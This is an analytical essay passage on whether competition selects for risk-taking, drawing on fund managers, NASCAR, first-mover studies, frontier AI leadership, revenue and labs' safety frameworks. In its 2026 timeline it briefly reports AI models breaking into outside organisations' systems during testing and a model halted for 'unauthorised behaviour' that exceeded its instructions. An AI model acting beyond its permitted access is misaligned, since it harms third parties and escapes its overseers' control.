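Later researchers questioned whether the managers had deliberately changed their funds' risk. In *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Schwarz (2012) showed that comparing funds' volatility between the two halves of the year can produce the same result even if managers ignore the rankings. Suppose share prices rise in the first half. Funds that happen to hold volatile shares will lead, and funds that happen to hold steady ones will trail. If every fund then returns to its usual level of risk, the trailing funds become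 more volatile and the leading funds less so. After correcting for this, Schwarz still found that managers who were behind took more risk in the second half.

Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, raised the separate doubt that a losing fund can become riskier even if its manager does nothing. This can happen because shares tend to become more volatile after they fall. They separated this effect from the changes managers made by trading. They found much the same tournament pattern when they assumed that each fund had kept its mid-year portfolio, and the managers' trading added little.

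*The who and how of hedge fund risk shifting* found a small effect of mid-year rank on risk-taking. A fund at the bottom of the rankings had second-half volatility 0.2% higher, on average, than a fund at the top, after allowing for the tendency of risk to drift back to normal. But the best performers also raised their risk, whereas a leader trying only to protect its position would have lowered it.

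Together, these studies moderately support the idea that laggards take more risks, though the raw figures probably overstate the effect. They provide little evidence about selection, because they measure what managers do within a year and don't track which funds close afterwards.

### Racing drivers with rivals close behind

Crashes in stock-car racing are a closer parallel to safety failures, because they can take out other drivers too. In *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) modelled the probability that a driver would crash in a given race, using data from NASCAR's Winston Cup from 1990 to 2003. They measured how many lower-ranked competitors were close enough to overtake each driver in the standings, and how crowded the places just above that driver were.

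Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals threatened to overtake them, and this threat affected crashes more than having higher-ranked rivals within reach. The threat had the greatest effect when rankings changed little from race to race. Bothner and colleagues suggest that stable rankings make drivers focus on the few competitors nearest to them.

This pattern differs from that in the two-firm models, where the player behind gambles and the leader plays safe. A driver with several rivals just below may take risks to keep their place. Ostler's model makes a similar prediction about established firms that face many risk-taking newcomers.

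However, crashes are an imperfect measure of risk-taking, because a careful driver can be hit by a reckless one and a driver who takes many chances may never crash. Bothner and colleagues observed drivers in ordinary races and didn't assign them to positions, so drivers in crowded parts of the rankings may also have differed in skill or equipment.

In a later study, O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski (2012) examined the Chase for the Cup, a play-off in which the top drivers compete for the championship while lower-ranked drivers race alongside them. They found more accidents in play-off races, where more was at stake, than in other races. In the races leading up to the play-off, a driver's rank relative to the leader was a particularly important predictor of accidents. The rise in accidents during the play-off doesn't show that the contenders alone were driving less carefully, because drivers with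 no chance of the title shared the danger in those races.

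## How long a lead lasts in frontier AI, and what developers stake on it

A company that gets ahead may stay ahead for years, unlike a racing driver, who starts each season level with the others. The longer a lead lasts, the more risk companies should be willing to take to get it.

The older evidence that pioneers prosper left out many that had failed. It also relied on companies to say whether they were pioneers, and in one widely used database 52% said they were, including direct competitors. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, measured how much difference omitting the failures made. Instead of relying on companies' own claims, they read articles and books written while each market was new. They studied 50 product categories and identified the first seller in 36 of them.

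| | Self-described pioneers in earlier studies | First sellers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Ignored or none found | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | About 30% | 10% | 28% |
| Led the market when studied | Almost half | 11% | 53% |

First sellers that survived had an average share of 19%, so leaving out the failures explains about half of the gap between 30% and 10%. The rest probably comes from successful companies that wrongly remembered being first. For example, Procter & Gamble began selling disposable nappies in shops in 1961, but Chux nappies had been on sale since 1950.

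The "early leaders" in the last column had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. On average they entered 13 years after the pioneer. In markets that began after the Second World War, the average was five years. Golder and Tellis suggest that companies might do better to let others go first and then commit large resources. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) describes how late entrants overtake pioneers by innovating, as Gillette did in razors.

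But the comparison with early leaders also has a survivorship bias. A company can choose to enter second and spend heavily, with no guarantee of having the largest share a few years later. The last column leaves out the companies that tried this and failed, so the table doesn't show that following is safer than pioneering.

Golder and Tellis also measured market share rather than profit. A pioneer that eventually failed may have earned well while it had no competitors. Golder and Tellis thought companies might still rush to be first because a small chance of lasting dominance could be worth the risk.

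### Seven weeks at the top

An AI model's lead now usually lasts weeks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each language model's results on many tests into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top spot has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay there is about seven weeks.

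But the top model can change while the top company stays the same. The table lists the models that set a new record from August 2025 to April 2026, based on Epoch's central estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Score | Days until the next record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 61 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 | 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
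| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | At least 54 |

On these figures, OpenAI had the top model for all but 23 of the 313 days to mid-June 2026. A lead lasted a few weeks if measured by model, but most of a year if measured by company.

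OpenAI's margin was sometimes tiny. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, and Epoch scored it 0.3 points lower. In June, Claude Fable 5 came equally close to GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 3 points below its score to 9 points above, so a 0.3-point gap is too small to show which company was ahead.

A company can also lose its technical lead and keep its customers. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, found that 16 laboratories had overtaken the original GPT-4 by November 2024. When users compared replies, they preferred OpenAI's best model to Google's only about 55% of the time. Yet OpenAI had far more users and revenue than its rivals, and Korinek and Vipra attribute this to its moving first.

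Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months since January 2026, up from three months in a study the previous October. The lag is longer by other measures. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. In cybersecurity the lag is 6 to 7 months, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

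### Who earns the money

Revenue is a better guide to the reward for leading than test scores are, but revenue figures are less reliable. AI companies often quote a *run rate*, recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Nobody audits it, and many published figures come from unnamed sources.

| Company and period | Revenue | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Over $13 billion | Outside estimate, unaudited |
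| OpenAI, March 2026 | Over $25 billion a year | Press report of a run rate, unaudited |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts in its share prospectus |
| Anthropic, April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | Interim accounts, normally unaudited |

Anthropic's revenue for the quarter is equivalent to about $46 billion a year. This doesn't prove Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, because the OpenAI figure is from a few months earlier and OpenAI was growing too. Epoch AI had calculated that after each company reached $1 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold annually and OpenAI's 3.4-fold. If those rates had continued, Anthropic would have been ahead by mid-2026. Epoch AI also warned that growth often slows as companies get bigger, and that Anthropic's had already slowed to sevenfold a year.

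Anthropic caught up, or nearly caught up, with OpenAI in revenue despite OpenAI's head start. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, three years after OpenAI built its first language model.

According to Epoch, China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, although their best models are only months behind. This suggests that the reward for being at the front is large. But customers abroad may avoid Chinese suppliers for other reasons, such as worries about data, so being a few months behind may not explain the whole gap.

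### The case that leads are weak

Some economists and lawyers expect AI to become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. Goldstein and Salib (2026) disagree in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (*Minnesota Law Review*). They accept that training the world's best model costs a huge amount, but argue that a company that waits can train an equally good one for much less.

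Waiting saves a developer money for two reasons. Better methods halve the cost of reaching a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years it costs an eighth as much. Each further improvement at the frontier also takes many times more computing power than the last, so a follower can get close to the leader at a small fraction of the expense. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a much better model in 2024 for just over $5 million. Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too.

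Competition also brings prices down. In April 2025 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that customers fed into its new o3 model. By August it charged $1.25 for GPT-5, a better model.

Goldstein and Salib don't expect AI companies to benefit from network effects as social media companies do. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems with answers a computer can check. Engineers have to design those problems, and having more users doesn't help them much. If chatbots instead improved mainly by learning from their users, the most popular one would improve fastest and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could become important again if models have to learn from work in the physical world.

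They illustrate their argument with a future in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year and keep 1% of it as profit. A company in that market would gain little by leading. But Anthropic kept about 8% of its revenue as operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, after paying for research. One quarter is weak evidence, and the company still made an operating loss over the half-year, but an 8% margin doesn't suggest that competition has already eliminated its profits.

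Goldstein and Salib's essay also focuses mainly on whether one firm can shut the others out, but a market with many competitors can still reward whichever is ahead at the moment. Goldstein and Salib want frontier companies to earn unusually high profits for a short time, to give them a reason to keep innovating. They argue that nobody can forecast which research will succeed, so society should let many companies make big bets, even though most will fail.

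### The case that leads are strong

Korinek and Vipra agreed that competition was fierce in 2024, with prices that barely covered the cost of running the models, but they took the opposite view of the long run. They expected the need for computing power, data and skilled staff to favour large companies, and they worried that one of them might come to dominate the market. They also worried about companies that own several stages of production.

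Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Along with Microsoft, they also sell it computing power, resell its models and compete with it, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains. A supplier that is also a rival could one day raise its prices or give its own models priority, though it also has a reason to keep its customer in business.

So far, having the most computing power hasn't guaranteed the best model. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI may have had slightly more than Google DeepMind, and that Anthropic was almost certainly well behind OpenAI. Six months later, Anthropic's best model was level with OpenAI's. This shows that a company could make up the difference quickly, but not that computing power is unimportant, because Anthropic was also spending much more by then.

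Business customers seem to stay with a developer. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the number of them that had paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from about 950 to 11,900 between September 2025 and September 2026. Its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But when demand is growing this fast, nobody can tell how many would leave if a rival offered something better.

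### AI that speeds up AI research

A lead might last much longer if the leader's models helped it build the next ones. Anthropic appears to be counting on this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless each generation of its models helps build the next.

AI assistance with research can widen a company's lead in capability without making it last longer. If AI ability doubles every year and one company is four months ahead of another, the leader's models are always about 26% more capable. If AI assistance speeds up research so that ability doubles every four months, the same lead makes them twice as capable. The lead is still four months long, because the follower gets the same assistance once its own models reach the level the leader's had reached.

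The leader would need another advantage to lengthen its lead, such as profits that buy more chips than the follower can afford. It could also keep its best model for its own researchers. If it sells that model instead, the follower's researchers can use it too, and the lead may shrink.

So faster research makes a lead more valuable even if it doesn't make the lead longer. With ability doubling every four months, a developer four months behind could lose every customer who needs the best model. The leader could also win outright if some level of ability were enough to end the contest.

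It is hard to tell how strong the loop is. Epoch found that OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling their use of coding agents, AI systems that write and test software, about every month. But this doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because the agents might be doing work that nobody would otherwise have thought worth paying for.

### An early bet on language models

Korinek and Vipra describe OpenAI as the first company to bet on large language models, starting with GPT-1 in 2018. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, and Google had far more money and computers. But Google spread its research over many approaches. Its subsidiary DeepMind was best known for one program that played Go and another that predicted protein shapes. The rapid rise of language models surprised both of Google's laboratories.

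OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise the outside money it needed, and Microsoft invested $1 billion on terms that reportedly capped its return at 100 times that sum. Such terms make sense for a project that will probably fail, because an investor who expected either the full capped return or nothing would break even with a 1% chance of success, ignoring the years of waiting.

OpenAI resembled the concentrated firms in the example based on Denrell's work, and Google resembled the diversified ones. If larger models had stopped improving in 2020, people might now cite OpenAI as an example of recklessness and praise Google for its breadth.

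Later cases show that spending more on computing power doesn't reliably produce a lead. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three best models in Korinek and Vipra's ranking. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which matched the score of OpenAI's o3 on Epoch's index. Less than a month later, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 3 points higher. Epoch's estimates suggest that xAI used seven or eight times as much computing power to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although Epoch labels both estimates speculative. In April 2026 DeepSeek beat Grok 4's score with about a fiftieth of the computing power.

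xAI's bet on Grok 4 lowered its rank but didn't force it out of the industry. xAI is now part of SpaceX and is still among the five developers with the most computing power.

### Promising more than a company earns

Developers now stake money on growth as well as methods. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, nearly four times its estimated 2025 revenue.

In April 2026, investors seemed to prefer a more careful company. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's spending discipline with OpenAI's heavy spending, which Bloomberg said had reduced demand for OpenAI's shares. Anthropic's restraint was relative, though. Epoch reported in November that Anthropic's spending on computing power was quadrupling every year while OpenAI's was tripling. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

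Anthropic has promised to spend much more. Estimates based on its October 2026 prospectus differ, probably because they count different contracts. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, highlights $441 billion. Kahawatungu counts about $637 billion in contracts with named suppliers, and Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

If the middle figure is right and Anthropic spreads the payments evenly over eight years, it would owe about $80 billion a year. If revenue stayed at its mid-2026 level of $46 billion a year, the company would fall at least $34 billion short each year, even if it spent nothing on anything else. Revenue would have to grow by about 70% just to pay for the computing power. That is modest compared with the fourteenfold growth between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, but Anthropic's revenue would not cover the payments if growth stopped before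 reaching that level.

The net loss in the prospectus is a poor measure of Anthropic's danger of going broke, because much of it came from the company becoming more valuable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of this was an accounting charge, mostly on loans that investors can swap for shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the right to swap, and accountants record that increase as a loss for the company.

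Anthropic had $131 billion in hand, by Mowshowitz's account, so it could cover the shortfall in the example for almost four years. Its larger risk is that demand might be lower than expected after it has signed the contracts.

Raising capital would then be harder too, because investors would see the same disappointing sales. Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $100 billion by selling shares to the public. But according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*, some investors cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, during a worldwide fall in technology shares. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) had argued that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of computing power. It also noted that the largest developers' plans cost far more than their profits and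 possibly more than they could raise.

These risks are mostly private. Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also shareholders, so they might renegotiate a contract rather than let the company fail. Like the refinancing in the earlier example, such rescues would keep gamblers in the industry who would otherwise have left.

### Developers that dropped out

The best-known companies to leave frontier AI don't fit well with the idea that selection left mostly risk-takers there. If it had, many of the companies that left should have been cautious.

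Inflection AI raised more than $1 billion in 2023 to build a personal chatbot. In March 2024, Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff. Adept, founded by former Google and OpenAI researchers, bet early on AI agents that could operate ordinary software. Amazon hired its chief executive and several colleagues in June 2024. Both companies seem to have been willing to take risks. Agents like those Adept had planned became one of the industry's main products after Adept had stopped competing, which suggests that the company was too early, or too short of money, to benefit.

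Both companies transferred much of their staff to richer ones. Exits like these are a weak form of selection, because the people who made the bets keep making them elsewhere, often with a larger budget.

A list of firms drawn up before anyone knew which would succeed is more informative than a list of famous failures. A 2023 market survey, which Korinek and Vipra reproduce, grouped some smaller suppliers as "others", including Anthropic, AI21 Labs, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Hugging Face, Alibaba, IBM and Baidu. Three years later, Anthropic was one of the leaders and Alibaba's models were not far behind. None of the other six is among the frontier developers that Goldstein and Salib name.

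Anthropic probably raised and spent more on frontier models than most of these companies, which gives the claim some support. But investors put more money into companies that are doing well, so heavy spending may be as much a result of success as a cause. IBM and Baidu also had other businesses and never had to stake everything on language models, and they stayed in business after falling behind or choosing a different market.

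### Whether the leaders fit the claim

Epoch counts five companies at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got there largely with outside investors' money and could have gone broke. Google and Meta funded their early models from advertising profits.

Google is the worst fit for the idea that only risk-takers survive. It was slow to commit to language models and fell behind, but its profits gave it time to recover, and by November 2025 it had briefly taken the lead. A start-up that made the same mistake might have closed. This advantage of rich companies may be shrinking, since even Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares in 2026.

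Founder control seems at first to fit the claim better, because a founder with most of the votes can keep taking risks after other shareholders want to stop. Anthropic's seven founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta in a similar way, and Musk runs the company that owns xAI.

But Google's founders also hold about half of their parent company's votes, and Google started the most cautiously. OpenAI took the most risk at the start, and its board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, which it did in November 2023, though he returned within days. Founder control therefore doesn't distinguish the companies that gambled from those that didn't. It could even help a company slow down, because a founder with control can resist investors who want to move faster.

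Five companies are also too few to show whether taking risks affected which companies survived. Suppose half of all the companies that ever tried to build frontier models were gamblers, and risk had no effect on survival. Five survivors would include at least three gamblers half the time, and at least four 19% of the time. If four-fifths had been gamblers instead, five survivors would include at least four gamblers 74% of the time.

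Nobody has a record of the bets that companies decided not to make. Learning whether boldness helped would require knowing which laboratories considered training a much larger model in 2019 but chose not to, and what happened to them. A company that never tried doesn't appear in a ranking of models, and its managers have little reason to publicize the decision. The largest bets also remain unsettled. Today's leaders have survived their early technical bets, but their financial ones are still open, and some of Anthropic's contracts run until 2033.

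Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on computing power rose about ninetyfold between 2023 and late 2026, and OpenAI's also rose quickly. Selection works only when firms exit, and these are the same companies making much larger bets than before. Most of the rise must therefore have come from their own decisions, whether because the prize had grown, they could afford more, or they were matching each other.

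## How the surviving AI developers have treated safety

The bets that built today's AI companies mostly risked the companies' own money and research. The claim that surviving firms tend to be risk-takers is more worrying when applied to safety, because if competition removes careful developers, those still at the front will be the ones that accept the most danger to everyone else.

On the *All-In* podcast in June 2024, David Sacks, an investor who later advised the White House on AI, predicted that companies that cared more about safety than their competitors would lose, because so many companies were competing to advance AI. He called this a "Darwinian effect" and said the situation was tragic.

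This prediction is about selection, so it comes true only if careful developers fall behind because of their care and then leave the industry or stop mattering. If every developer became less careful, the public would be in more danger, but Sacks would still be wrong about the cause.

### Whether a careful developer can pull others along

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), accepts that commercial competition can push companies to cut corners, but argues that a careful company at the front can push others to be more careful, in a "Race to the Top". When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have the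 same effect.

Amodei's argument depends on companies imitating each other, which can spread caution as well as risk-taking. He also concedes that although the leading company has the most influence over the others, it speeds up the whole field by staying in the lead.

Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic. In September 2023 it became the first developer to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union built on them. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their first frameworks in February 2025, the deadline companies had accepted at a government summit in Seoul the year before. Pressure from governments may explain the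 spread of these frameworks as much as competition for staff does.

If Anthropic is the careful developer, Sacks's prediction looks wrong so far. Anthropic has caught up or nearly caught up with OpenAI in revenue. Its stock market debut on 19 November 2026 raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, days before the debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. If the coalition is right, Anthropic may have stayed in front by becoming less careful. Its sales figures are consistent with its having stayed careful or not, so the better evidence is whether its promises and conduct changed as it grew.

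### Clauses that let a company relax its safeguards

Developers' written promises often depend on what their rivals do. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, examined the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six appeared to let a company consider rivals' models when deciding how much protection its own models needed.

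| Developer and date | What the framework allowed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Lowering its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Making some protections depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones (removed in September 2025) |
| Meta, February 2025 | Treating a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
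| OpenAI, April 2025 | Adjusting its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous system without comparable ones |

Amazon and Microsoft used vaguer wording. They compare what a model adds with what existing tools offer, and those tools may include rivals' models.

OpenAI set itself the strictest conditions. It must confirm that the rival's system really is that dangerous, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the risk publicly and to press the American government to act.

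The reasoning behind these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's unprotected model, a second company achieves little by refusing to help. But Williams and colleagues point out that this holds only if the terrorist knows about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it, and gains nothing from using two models together. They think the last condition is unlikely, because different models have different strengths.

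The reasoning fails for some other dangers. If two careless developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of their AI, the chance that at least one does is almost 2%, so the second developer adds nearly as much danger as it would alone. Harm to ordinary users, such as bad medical advice, also grows with the number of people who use a poorly protected model.

Companies also struggle to judge each other's safeguards because they keep many of the details secret. Williams and colleagues warn that a company may overrate its own protections and underrate its rivals'. Two equally careful companies could then each relax its safeguards, wrongly believing that the other's are weaker.

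Decisions that are each accurately judged to add little risk could still add up to a large increase. If ten decisions each raise the industry's total risk by 5%, together they raise it by 63%. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival it is responding to doesn't prevent this buildup, because the standard it must beat can keep falling.

In principle, such a clause could also encourage restraint, as the threat of a rival's response does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plans. But safeguards are harder for rivals to observe than released models.

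The clauses are a written example of the incentive effect, since they let a company take less care when a rival does. No company has to leave the industry for this to happen.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

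Anthropic explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would fall behind and no longer be able to do useful safety research. This is close to Sacks's argument, although Anthropic's strategy is meant to prove him wrong.

Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen. It weakened its promise because it expected careful developers to lose, not because any had. This is an incentive effect, since a company that fears selection against caution may become less cautious before any selection takes place.

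Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with narrower promises, which apply mainly to "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no rival will have one soon | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
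| Every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their protection, delaying if necessary |
| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one rival has weak safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes a race like the present one, in which the best model usually stays ahead for only a few weeks, so Anthropic would rarely have clear evidence that nobody was about to catch up. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's default has also changed. It used to promise strong protections and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did less. Now it promises weaker protections, which it will strengthen if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

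The change affected future promises more than existing safeguards. Anthropic kept its protections against the use of its models to make chemical or biological weapons. But it dropped its unilateral promise to protect its most advanced models from theft by the best-resourced governments, and now recommends that protection as a standard for the whole industry.

The old pledge may always have been weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if rivals weren't meeting similar standards. Williams and Freund already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They concluded that admitting this was better than making a promise the company wouldn't keep, but feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

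They also describe a fault in Anthropic's old policy. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached a danger threshold, it might have to take very expensive precautions or pause, which gave it a reason not to. On 10 February 2026, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

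The timing fits the worry about incentives, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic misjudged the model. The company also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than the one before it.

Anthropic continued its safety work after weakening its promises. Its new policy requires regular reports on risk and a public list of safety goals, which the company describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that worked at least as well as the outside testers it pays. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, although Anthropic assessed the result itself.

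In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. A later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises didn't cover. Anthropic delayed a model before the end of the year.

### What the developers did in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Event | Which effect it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Incentive |
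| 21 July to 18 September | News emerges that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have broken into other organisations' systems | Possibly incentive, but the cause is unclear |
| September | Amodei calls on the industry to slow down | Neither clearly |
| September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Neither |
| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Neither |
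| 30 November | Anthropic delays training its next model | Neither |

None of these events shows a selection effect, because no developer left the frontier as a result.

The break-ins happened while companies were testing their models. A company in a hurry might fail to isolate its tests, which would be an incentive effect, but the accidents alone aren't evidence enough that haste caused them. KTVU reports that Meta blamed a setup error in a test that an outside firm ran.

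The number of accidents a company reports is also a poor measure of its carelessness. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. A company that reviewed fewer might have reported none. Google's three break-ins happened in May, but the company disclosed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about them. A developer that never tested its models' hacking abilities wouldn't have had this kind of accident, but its customers might have been in more danger.

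Careful developers probably gained little from the accidents either. Four of the leading developers had similar accidents within months of each other, so customers had few obviously safer companies to switch to.

OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. This doesn't fit a simple picture in which developers race to release models regardless of the danger. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, and OpenAI could lose customers or face lawsuits over it. The decision therefore shows that OpenAI will hold back a model when some of the danger falls on OpenAI, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would treat a danger that fell only on others.

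Amodei's September essay called for evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, for democratic governments and industry to control the pace of AI together, and for cooperation with China. Self-interest could explain these proposals as well as concern for the public could, and some outsiders doubted that Anthropic wanted to slow down. In June, when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think the call was genuine (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

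The industry's most visible joint response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Amodei, it encouraged steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. But the accord is voluntary and, as Gan noted, does not change the reward for speed.

In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from that month to January, and said the delay could be longer if its safety work wasn't going well enough. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the decision. Press accounts differ on the scope of the pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a halt to general releases of new advanced models as well as the delay in training.

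Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei argued leading American developers are often only a few months apart, which makes six weeks a substantial delay. But it needn't decide the race. By direct calculation from Gan's baseline model, arriving six weeks after two equal rivals would lower a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 31%. Anthropic had also raised $81 billion eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait more easily than a start-up that needed a new model to attract its next investors.

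Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors didn't expect careful companies to lose, because it reflects only one morning's trading and the rise may have had other causes. Rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which the company didn't confirm, and some investors may have taken the delay as a sign that its next model was unusually powerful.

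Another of Anthropic's decisions gives a rough idea of how much competition limits its caution. Amodei wants a common rule that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. On its own, Anthropic will try a wait of only 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, though this may be because it wants to start with a short trial.

### Who stays inside the companies

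Selection can also happen among a company's employees. If the most worried ones resign, the company may become bolder even though nobody has changed their mind. For example, suppose a tenth of the staff want the company to slow down, and 20% of them leave each year, compared with 10% of everyone else. If new recruits have the same mix of views as the staff who remain, the share who want to slow down falls to about 6% in five years.

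Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, some because they believed it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety and later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of its stock market debut. These cases show that some critics left, but not whether critics leave more often than other staff.

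Hiring may instead favor careful developers. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits came because of its reputation for responsible practices. Their previous employers may have become less careful when they left, but such moves can shift caution from one developer to another without reducing it across the industry, as may have happened when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI.

Managers can also change the balance directly. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, then began moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Its policy protects employees who report safety concerns from retaliation and bars agreements that would stop them from raising those concerns publicly. At OpenAI, researchers' objections helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, so in that case people who disagreed could influence the company without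 leaving it.

There is almost no systematic evidence about promotion. A proper test would record employees' views on risk when they join, then compare how long they stay and how far they rise. It would also check whether those who object to a decision still have the same job two years later. Even this might miss part of the effect, because managers can favour people who share their outlook without asking about risk, such as by looking for someone who "fits in". Published resignation letters can't replace such records, because people who leave quietly don't publish any.

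### Which rules would change what pays

Liability could make competitor clauses less attractive. Williams and colleagues argue that if a company recognises a danger, protects against it and then weakens that protection because a rival has weakened its own, it can hardly claim that any resulting harm was unforeseeable.

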